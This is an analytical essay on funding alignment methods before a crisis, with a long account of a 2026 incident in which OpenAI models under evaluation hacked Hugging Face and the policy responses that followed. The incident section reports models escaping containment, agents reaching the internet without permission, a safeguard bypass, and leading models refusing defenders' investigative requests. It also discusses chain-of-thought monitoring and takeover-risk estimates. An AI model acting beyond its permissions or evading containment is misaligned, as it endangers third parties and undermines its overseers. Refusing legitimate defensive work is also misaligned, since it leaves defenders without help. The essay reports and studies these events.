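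Large networks are hard to verify because the work can grow explosively with the size of the network. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifying networks with more than a few million neurons remains a challenge. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes the practical limit as far below the scale of any modern general-purpose model, and proposes attaching a small, verifiable module to a large model instead of verifying the whole model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current techniques can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems will behave. There is therefore no estimate of what it would cost to verify a whole frontier model.

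Somebody also has to write down what counts as unsafe. This is manageable for a robot that must not hit a wall, but much harder for a model that must not mislead its users. If the rule is badly written, a proof that the system follows it could give false confidence.

### A cheap method that companies already use

Pretraining data filtering, by contrast, requires very little extra computing power. Before training a model, a company removes text about subjects it doesn't want the model to learn, such as biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the most thorough filter added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training, and a simpler one added 0.61 per cent.

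Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested filtering at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Its other abilities did not decline significantly.

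Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing individual tokens from the training data had a larger effect than removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Token filtering made their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, about as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which makes them less likely to fail on the next generation.

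Rathi and Radford note that most frontier companies already use basic filtering for safety, so companies adopted this method without waiting for a crisis. But outsiders can't tell how well the filters work. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that none of the developers who say they filter describe their method, how much text they removed or precisely what effect it had.

Filtering is also a narrower safeguard than most alignment methods, because it mainly limits what a malicious user can get from a model rather than the goals the model pursues. Chen and colleagues suggest also filtering out research papers that explain how an AI system could deceive people, but they hadn't tested this.

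Filtering is slow to introduce, even though it is cheap. A company has to filter the text before it trains a model, so if it adopts a filter the day after an accident, the filter protects its next model but not the one that caused the accident. Weight-sparse training has the same limitation. The lead time for any method that has to be applied before or during training includes a whole training run.

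### How methods go stale

Advances in AI have already led ARIA, the British government's research agency, to drop part of a programme meant to do safety work in advance. ARIA began the programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) says that progress in AI had "fundamentally altered our path" and that the agency had stopped investing in specialised AI systems that would use its verification tools. Ammann, in the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, says that £18 million intended for training went to the tools instead. The programme also turned to making society more resilient, because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

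In about two years, part of the technical plan had lost its purpose and the expected demand had receded. The tools survived, probably because they don't depend on a particular AI model; a proof checker, for example, can check a proof no matter which model wrote it.

Methods that do depend on a particular kind of model are harder to keep ready. The weight-sparse models and those of Mack and colleagues both use versions of GPT-2's design, which dates from 2019. If companies change how they build or train models, somebody has to adapt the method and measure its cost again. Madsen and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their concept layer on two types of language model. A method can also fail because models become more capable, for instance if they learn to recognise the test researchers use to check the method. The engineers who understood the code may also have left by the time the method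 is needed.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a similar decay in systems for detecting AI emergencies. Without continuous investment, they turn into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Companies have little reason to keep paying for standby capacity that mostly benefits others.

Keeping a method ready can cost more than developing it. Suppose a method costs $4 million to develop and $1 million a year to adapt to new models. If a crisis comes after eight years, upkeep will have cost twice as much as development. A funder could instead stop maintaining the method and pay to revive it after a crisis. That is sensible if revival takes a few weeks, but not if it takes a year.

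### Who can test a method at full scale

An outside group can rarely find out whether its method works on a frontier model. It needs access to an AI company's model to test a method applied after training, or a frontier-scale training run to test one that changes the training itself. The company controls both, and it will be expected to pay for the method if the test succeeds.

A company's cooperation doesn't guarantee a full-scale test either. The research company AE Studio worked with Anthropic on a method that confines dangerous knowledge, such as virology, to modules that engineers can remove from a finished model. One training run produced a model with four modules that could be kept or removed in 16 combinations. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the method matched data filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.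 But nobody had tested it at frontier scale, and Anthropic wasn't sure it would use the method in a product.

Forecasts can partly replace a full-scale test. Madsen and colleagues trained a range of small models, fitted curves to the results and predicted how Steerling-8B would perform. Their forecast of its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. A simpler extrapolation had given 2.25. They also forecast four measures of interpretability, and three of the forecasts were close.

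The remaining measure shows how well the model separates labelled concepts from unlabelled ones, and lower scores are better. Steerling scored 1.55. Madsen and colleagues present this as better than expected, because one of their formulas had predicted 2.16. But their other formula, which fitted the small models better, had predicted 0.62. Forecasts like these might help persuade a regulator that a method deserves a full-scale test, but a company that opposed the method could cite the less favourable forecast.

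A government could require companies to let outsiders test current models. This would cost a company far less than adopting a method that takes up a fifth of its working time, and it would be useful even if no accident ever happened.

### A company's decision or a legal requirement

A company's willingness to adopt costly alignment methods voluntarily depends on who inside it is worried about misalignment. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical company where only about ten people are seriously concerned. The company will reverse anything they introduce unless it is cheap, uses little computing power and requires little of their colleagues, which rules out costly methods.

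A frightened management might accept more. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and willing to slow down for several months, which Greenblatt calls Plan C. Such a company could use some of its lead to apply a costly method, if the method were ready. But according to the plan, rivals who are racing hard will refuse an alignment solution whose tax stays high, even if the leader gives it to them. The method would then protect only the leader's models, and only until a rival overtook the leader.

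A law can bind a company's rivals too, at least those within its reach. It also gives companies time to comply, so engineers can finish the work after it passes, as they did with train control. A company's managers need working code and people to run it, but legislators can start with a convincing demonstration, as long as there is a way to tell whether companies are complying.

### Rules that name a technique and rules that name a result

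A law can specify what companies must install or what they must achieve. The American tanker law did the first by requiring double hulls. An inspector can see whether a ship has one. Such a rule also guarantees demand for the required technology, which gives its makers a reason to invest.

The "ideas lying around" argument fits poorly with a technology that changes every few months. If a legislature alarmed by an accident in late 2025 had required weight-sparse training, no company could have afforded to train a frontier model that way. Within a year, the rule would also have excluded cheaper designs that might have served some of the same purposes.

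A rule that specifies a result lasts longer. It might require a company to identify which internal features led to a particular decision, and to show an outsider that changing those features changes the decision. Companies could use any design that passed, but they will look for the cheapest one. Steerling might well pass this test, although it leaves most of the model's workings unexplained. Ruling that out would require a harder test, such as finding a goal that the examiners had secretly trained into a model.

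So a result rule is only as good as its test, and there isn't yet an agreed test for interpretability. Designing one may be the most durable kind of pre-building, since a test can outlast several generations of methods. A costly method that passes is still useful, because companies will say that the standard is impossible to meet, and a working example is the best answer to that, even if every company eventually complies in some other way.

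### Whether the method arrives in time

A simple calculation shows how much lead time matters. Suppose half of all policy windows have closed after m months, and that an open window is always equally likely to close in the next month, however long it has already been open. Half the windows then remain after m months, a quarter after 2m and an eighth after 3m. A method with a lead time of L months is ready before the window closes with probability

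2^(−L/m).

If the median time available is six months, a method that needs 24 months has a 6 per cent chance of being ready in time, compared with 71 per cent for one that needs three months.

A law with a compliance period improves the odds for the slow method. If companies get D = 18 months to comply, a method that takes 24 months will meet the deadline if the law passes in month six or later. The window therefore has to stay open for only six months, and the chance of that is 50 per cent.

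| Median length of window | Lead time 24 months | Lead time 3 months | Lead time 24 months, with 18 months to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 6 months | 6 per cent | 71 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 12 months | 25 per cent | 84 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 24 months | 50 per cent | 92 per cent | 84 per cent |

The result depends heavily on the median, which nobody has measured for AI policy. Earlier cases suggest anything from a few weeks to two years. For the slow method without a compliance period, raising the median from three months to 24 increases the chance more than a hundredfold.

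The result also depends on the assumption that windows close at a constant rate. Suppose half of all crises open windows with a median length of two months, and the other half 24 months. The overall median is still about five and a half months, but there is now a 25 per cent chance that a window stays open long enough for a 24-month method. A few long windows can make slow methods viable, and the years of legislation after September 11 suggest that such windows exist.

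The calculation for a law also assumes that legislators already find the method credible and that the law can pass as soon as its supporters want it to. If there were only a one in five chance that legislators found the method credible, the 50 per cent chance would fall to 10 per cent. If Congress needs at least 12 months to pass the law, a window with a median length of six months has a 25 per cent chance of staying open long enough, however ready the method is. The deadline would then fall at least 30 months after the accident, so a method that needs 24 months would be as likely to meet it as one that needs three months.

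Finishing a method early therefore makes the most difference when a company decides for itself, but that is also when a costly method is least welcome. If the aim is a law, making the method credible is probably more important than finishing it.

### The objection that political will is the bottleneck

Some people who work on AI policy think the shortage is of political will, not methods. Companies don't use all the safeguards they already know about, and governments have required few of them. On this view, another expensive method would also go unused.

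Greenblatt's estimates seem to show a large benefit from political will. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, his most favourable scenario, and at about 45 per cent under Plan D, which relies on a small team inside a company. In 2026 he raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent, which makes the benefit smaller but still large. These are one researcher's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

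But the lower risk under Plan A comes largely from the work people would do to make AI systems safer during the ten years that international cooperation would provide. Under Greenblatt's Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. A method that took two years to get ready could use up that whole period, while one that was nearly ready would leave time to find its flaws.

The earlier inequality multiplies will by readiness. Suppose the chance of a demand shock is 10 per cent, and having a method ready raises its chance of adoption after a shock by 30 percentage points. Readiness then raises the overall chance of adoption by 3 percentage points. Raising the chance of a shock by five points would add another 1.5, while raising the effect of readiness by five points would add only 0.5. With these numbers, and if both improvements cost the same, the objection is right that the next dollar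 should go to raising the chance of a shock. If that chance were 60 per cent, readiness would be the better investment.

An interpretability researcher may also make a poor lobbyist, so the choice falls mainly to funders. They could reasonably take the objection as a reason to stop funding additional methods that nobody will use. It is a much weaker argument against developing one or two existing methods until an official can watch them work. Such a demonstration can itself create political will, because it is easier to demand something after seeing it done.

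### The objection that AI will do the research

AI systems now do a good deal of research, so perhaps engineers could wait for the crisis and then quickly build what they need. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who directed a group of AI agents in the evenings and at weekends. Within weeks, they had used a proof checker to prove a 1990 theorem about switching networks and submitted a chip based on it for manufacture. The paper concludes that machine-checked proof, once an expensive luxury, is now an economical way of working. In interpretability research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also gave Mack and colleagues the mathematical construction that keeps their features from interfering with one another.

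ARIA's experience is also a reason to wait, because the agency would have spent £18 million on training that faster AI progress made less worthwhile. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* argues more generally that the later a company slows down, the more its AI systems will speed up safety work, and the more useful that work will be.

How much AI shortens the lead time depends on which steps it can't speed up. Suppose 18 of the 24 months are research and the other six are full-scale testing and installation, which depend on hardware and people's schedules. If AI makes the research three times as fast, the lead time falls to 12 months, and the chance of being ready within a window with a median length of six months rises from 6 to 25 per cent. If the research becomes ten times as fast, the chance is 41 per cent. Even if the research took no time, the chance would be only 50 per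 cent. An already tested method that needed three months to install would still have a 71 per cent chance of being ready.

So AI-assisted research could remove much of the advantage of pre-building, perhaps two-thirds in this example. In some ways, the estimate also overstates the case for waiting. The chip was a small, well-defined system, and its proof doesn't show how a neural network will behave. Ammann warns that people's ability to check software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. After an accident in which an AI system had worked around its restrictions, officials might also hesitate to trust a safeguard that a similar system had designed the previous week. The roadmap predicts that, at some point, AI systems doing research would have to wait for humans to understand their results well enough to check them.

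Faster research would also make today's methods obsolete sooner. That is a reason not to spend long refining a method for one model, but it makes a good test more valuable. If AI systems can produce twenty candidate safeguards in the month after an accident, companies, regulators and independent researchers will need to have agreed beforehand on how to decide which ones work.

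## What governments and developers adopted after the 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

The response to the attack tests the argument for developing alignment methods before a crisis. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response, and six companies had made unenforceable promises. OpenAI, however, had greatly expanded its use of a compute-intensive form of monitoring that it already knew how to do.

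### Proposals that predated the attack

The Trump administration had come into office intending to leave AI companies alone, but officials in Washington were worried about AI well before July. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, date the change to April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that it alarmed security officials and financial regulators. In early June, Trump signed an order to set up a classified process for evaluating what leading models could do in a cyberattack. The order invited companies to give the government access to their models 30 days before release, but ruled out compulsory licensing.

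The government soon acted as if it had a licensing system anyway, delaying and withdrawing models even before the attack gave it a new reason to. That month it imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the public version with more safeguards, after Amazon found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. OpenAI said officials had also asked it to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that later attacked Hugging Face.

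Other proposals were circulating by mid-July. On 10 June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory third-party tests. The White House was reviewing a plan for an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body with voluntary membership at first.

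In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had released a draft bill on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page bill would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. It joined a growing number of proposed frameworks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group already thought it did too little.

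All this makes it hard to say when the policy window opened. If it opened with Mythos, it had been open for three months when OpenAI made its disclosure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed, thought the attack might not lead to regulation by itself but came on top of earlier shocks. Most of what politicians proposed after the attack closely resembled proposals from June. Friedman's theory predicts this resemblance, but the same bills might have been introduced that summer without any attack.

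### From the disclosure to December

| Date in 2026 | Days since disclosure | Event | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI discloses its models' role | Several later disclosures of other incidents |
| 23 July | 2 | House members introduce a "kill switch" bill and the first FRONTIER Act | Neither is law; Trahan has revised FRONTIER |
| 28 July | 7 | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | A request to the US government |
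| 18 August | 28 | OpenAI announces a training pause and wider monitoring | Monitoring in use; a second pause came in September |
| 29 September | 70 | Senate talks stall; six companies sign a White House accord | No Senate law; accord voluntary |
| 16 October | 87 | Politico reveals Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic has promised to revise it |
| 3 November | 105 | Midterm elections | Democrats take over Congress in January |
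| 9 November | 111 | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | Adopted, with no deadlines; the US did not sign |
| 18 November | 120 | Recommendations on AI in California | Advice, not law |
| 19 November | 121 | House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| 3 December | 135 | White House task force sets dates for hiring auditors | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December |

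Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the kill-switch bill. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company without a working switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order up to $20 million a day. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide later which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The bill would give officials a power and postpone the technical questions, much as Congress did in the bank rescue.

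Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day, with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. The June draft already included audits, so they can't have been a response to the attack. In Kingdon's terms, the sponsors had a ready proposal and a problem in the news, but still lacked favourable politics.

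Republican leaders were the main obstacle. By mid-September Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch that week.

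The next day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Republican senator, was about to ask the Senate to approve by unanimous consent a kill switch that companies would control, whereas Lieu and Moran would let the government order a shutdown. Kennedy thought any larger AI bill was impossible before the election and probably in the weeks after it. On 29 September Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who had been negotiating a bill for the two parties, confirmed in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that there would be no committee action before the election.

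The White House preferred an agreement with the companies. In early August it invited them to review a safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). On 29 September, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), Trump and six companies agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and reviews by a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

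In December, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, agreed deadlines for the accord with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three things each company must do by 31 December: form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Journalists and legislators can check whether companies meet the deadlines, but the deadlines don't show how good the audits will be.

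### What people thought had happened

People interpreted the attack in ways that could support almost any policy. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI systems, told Kahn and Forlini that the attack should make people take loss of control seriously. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first safety incident he had felt physically, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Gwern is right that a warning shot depends on its audience, and this one persuaded some people quickly.

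Some security specialists saw a more ordinary failure. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected that OpenAI had failed to control its testing laboratory. Others thought that researchers had put too much effort into safeguards inside models and too little into containing models from outside. OpenAI's explanation is closer to these views. In an interview summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the known escapes were accidents from one cluster of testing in May and June, involving the same few models and a flawed procedure that OpenAI had since dropped.

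According to Chen, better test procedures and stronger containment deal with most of the problem. A company might reasonably conclude that it does not need a costly method that changes how models are trained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, rejects this diagnosis. He complains that OpenAI regards the problem as "mostly prosaic" and that its technical report contains almost none of the models' written reasoning. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a separate report with Redwood Research that includes such reasoning. This is encouraging because outsiders had enough of the record to offer their own account, whereas after many industrial accidents the company's version is the only detailed one for months.

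On the day of Chen's interview, OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents had reached the public internet without permission. It was the first since the company introduced its preventive measures. This weakens Chen's claim that the trouble came from one abandoned procedure, though one further incident can't show how much the new measures helped.

Others doubted OpenAI's motives. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the disclosure was mainly public relations, since a model that can hack a company by itself must be powerful. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied. Both may be right. A company can benefit from looking powerful and still have a serious problem, and people who suspect marketing have an easy reason to ignore it.

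Some people also used the attack to argue for fewer restrictions, which the simple version of the pre-building argument doesn't account for. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that leading American models had refused to help his staff investigate, because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. His staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. Delangue concluded that defenders need open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University, wanted American policy to support open models good enough that companies wouldn't have to rely on Chinese ones.

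This is a strong argument about defence, because a hospital under attack can't wait while a model's developer decides whether its questions are suspicious, and it may not want to send confidential files to another company. But an attacker can also download an open model and remove its safeguards. Robert Trager, of Oxford University, expected governments to restrict open models with advanced cyber abilities and thought they would then have to help defend the organisations that lost access to them. Giving vetted defenders access to less restricted models would address part of Delangue's complaint, though they would still need somebody's permission.

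The dispute matters for costly methods because a rule that a developer must monitor its model is hard to apply to a copy running on someone else's computer. If legislators respond to the attack by encouraging open models, such a rule may reach fewer systems. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue's own requests to OpenAI were for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

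### Whether the window closed and reopened

Everett and Gold wrote that the pre-election window was nearly shut 57 days after the disclosure. On day 136, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills that were more serious than anything Congress had considered in July. The midterms probably weren't what reopened the window, because Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote on 19 October, two weeks before the election, that it "feels wide open".

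Semafor's reporters were judging whether Congress could pass a law before 3 November, while Hashim was writing about how much regulation people were willing to consider. Herweg and her colleagues distinguish agenda windows from decision windows. In their terms, the agenda window stayed open through the autumn and the decision window had not yet opened. If so, the stronger bills don't show that a closed window reopened.

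Further incidents probably helped keep attention up. *Media Monitor* describes a steady series of disclosures about other hacks. The Australian government complained that OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the attack and that the company had ignored them. In late September OpenAI paused training on its latest models for a second time. This pattern is closer to the flood insurance data, in which each new flood brought buyers back, than to a single burst of attention that fades.

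The sponsors also pointed to incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies, and her colleague Don Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. On 13 September, Senator Adam Schiff had endorsed placing independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). His MONITOR Act followed in December, so at least part of the Act's proposal predates the election.

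The election may have done more to change what the bills contained. The June draft offered companies a three-year freeze on state laws, which made it unpopular with safety advocates and some Democrats. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined Trahan's revised version by then, although they were still talking. With Democrats about to take control of Congress, Trahan had less need to offer concessions to Republicans. This explanation fits the timing but is an inference, and safety advocates' criticism of the freeze since June may also have contributed.

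None of the bills is close to becoming law, and those already introduced expire when the new Congress meets in January. Trump still opposed legislation at the end of September. If he hasn't changed his mind, supporters will need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor. But four and a half months without a law is weak evidence of failure, because the laws requiring collision avoidance systems and double hulls each took sixteen months or more to pass after the accidents that prompted them.

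### What the bills and agreements would do

All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would arrange evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and what a company has to prove. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the evaluations under both the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

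The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies to examine a model before the company used it internally and before it released it. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, and Wallich told Fortune that most existing AI rules don't cover this stage. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A class action filed in California over the attack may show how far existing law already does so. The lawyers who filed it argue that a model acting by itself is no defence.

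| Kind of measure | Proposed or used before the attack | Proposed afterwards | In effect in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary government access before release | Government testers inside companies | Voluntary access |
| Audits | Twice-yearly audits in the June draft | Registered or independent evaluators | Six companies' promise to hire auditors |
| Licensing | Temporary export controls; requests to delay a release | Approval before release | No licensing law, but informal pressure |
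| Shutdown powers | Export controls, which forced a withdrawal | Two kill-switch bills; blocking powers in all three December bills | No new power |
| Pacing | Hassabis's call for an international body that could slow the industry | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | OpenAI's own pauses |
| Alignment methods | Some monitoring of models | Required levels of human oversight | OpenAI's wider monitoring |

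Most of the effort went into deciding who may inspect or stop a model. Such measures are easy to explain to the public and make sense under many diagnoses of the problem. An auditor, for example, can be useful whether the cause was poor security or a model with the wrong goals. The measures also let companies, or a later regulator, choose the technical methods. This supports Shlegeris's warning that outside pressure may favour measures that outsiders can understand.

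Audits were an idea that was ready and got adopted, at least in a weak form. They were in the June draft, Amodei had called for outside tests, and by the end of September six companies had promised to accept auditors. But the promise is much less demanding than the June draft, which fixed how often audits would happen and would have had the force of law. Under the accord, a company can meet the only audit deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, whatever the auditor later finds.

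Anthropic's draft bill shows that companies use policy windows too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

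An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not have met that threshold by itself. Hashim thought the draft was weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft. Anthropic said the proposals came from a framework it had promoted since June. Having a draft law ready gave it an advantage over critics, who had to respond to its text. The leak reduced that advantage by letting critics argue about the draft before any legislator had introduced it.

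Pacing moved fastest from an idea to legal text. On 28 July, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up faster than people can control it. It says that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

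The people who signed this request for pre-building would have to use the result. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected the same day that talk of AI doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous, though his own chief scientist had signed. 虎嗅网 also reports a suspicion that leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were losing their lead. The signatories' employers do have an interest in rules that bind everyone, but this also follows from the first premise of the argument, since developers who can't risk slowing down alone should want a rule that slows their rivals.

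The SAFE AI draft, which followed four months later, would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Nobody has yet built the tools that the signatories asked for, so the sponsors are proposing the power before there is a method for using it, as Congress did with train control. CAISI would need a measure of capabilities that companies can't easily manipulate, and 18 months may not be long enough to agree on one.

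Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of its rules would begin in September 2028, more than two years after the attack. A group that started work on a costly method in December 2026 would have 21 months to finish it. Under this bill, a group could therefore start after the policy window opened and still finish in time, but it would have to design its method for models that don't exist yet.

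### The costly method that OpenAI took up

No government has required a particular alignment method in response to the attack. The accord asks companies to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models but lets each company decide how. If the SAFE AI Act passes, a regulator might choose to use its oversight clause to require something like staged approval.

On 18 August, four weeks after its disclosure, OpenAI went further on its own and announced changes in three areas: more secure research environments, wider monitoring of its models' reasoning, and more alignment research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls the second "chain-of-thought monitoring". A model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Chain-of-thought monitoring is an alignment method because it checks those steps for signs that the model is planning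 something it shouldn't.

The new monitoring also requires much more computing, about 20 per cent extra according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late September Chen said that OpenAI now monitored all training runs, having previously concentrated on deployed models, and had moved between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing from training to safety. Both figures could be correct, because the 20 per cent may apply to only some of OpenAI's work. For example, if monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed for work that uses 40 per cent of OpenAI's computers, it takes up 8 per cent of the total.

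A tax of about that size was the first example of a costly method. Extra computing doesn't always slow a company down by the same proportion, because a rich company can buy more. But OpenAI evidently didn't think monitoring every training run was worth the cost before July, and it did afterwards. This is the clearest case so far of an AI developer adopting a costly method after a shock, and it happened faster than any of the legislation.

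The case also supports the premise about availability. OpenAI was already using a version of this chain-of-thought monitoring, and researchers had published a paper arguing for it in 2025. A company that already uses a method can extend it within weeks. OpenAI's announcements don't suggest that it turned to a more ambitious method from outside, such as weight-sparse training or formal verification of a whole model, neither of which was ready for a frontier system. Still, OpenAI's choice owed little to anyone keeping an unwanted technique alive, because the company had a use for chain-of-thought monitoring before the crisis. The crisis made it willing to pay for much more of it.

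Even the monitoring was only partly a response to the attack. OpenAI's other stated reason for its August changes was early evidence that Astra, its next model, might cross the "critical" threshold for cyber abilities in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI might therefore have expanded its monitoring that autumn without the attack, though probably later or with less urgency.

OpenAI also deliberately slowed its training, as Heath (2026) describes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* and Reuters describes in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold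 for longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI delayed its most valuable work without a law requiring its rivals to do the same. Under the first premise, a company in a race is unlikely to do this with ordinary incentives, but the public failure had changed OpenAI's incentives because customers and governments wanted to know whether they could trust it.

By 18 November, OpenAI had extended the monitoring further, to most internal and external uses, including every internal use in which a model could operate tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes monitoring as one of several layers, alongside alignment training, isolated test environments and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI had concluded from the attack that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models. The extra monitoring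 was still in place four months after the disclosure, although the company could drop it at any time.

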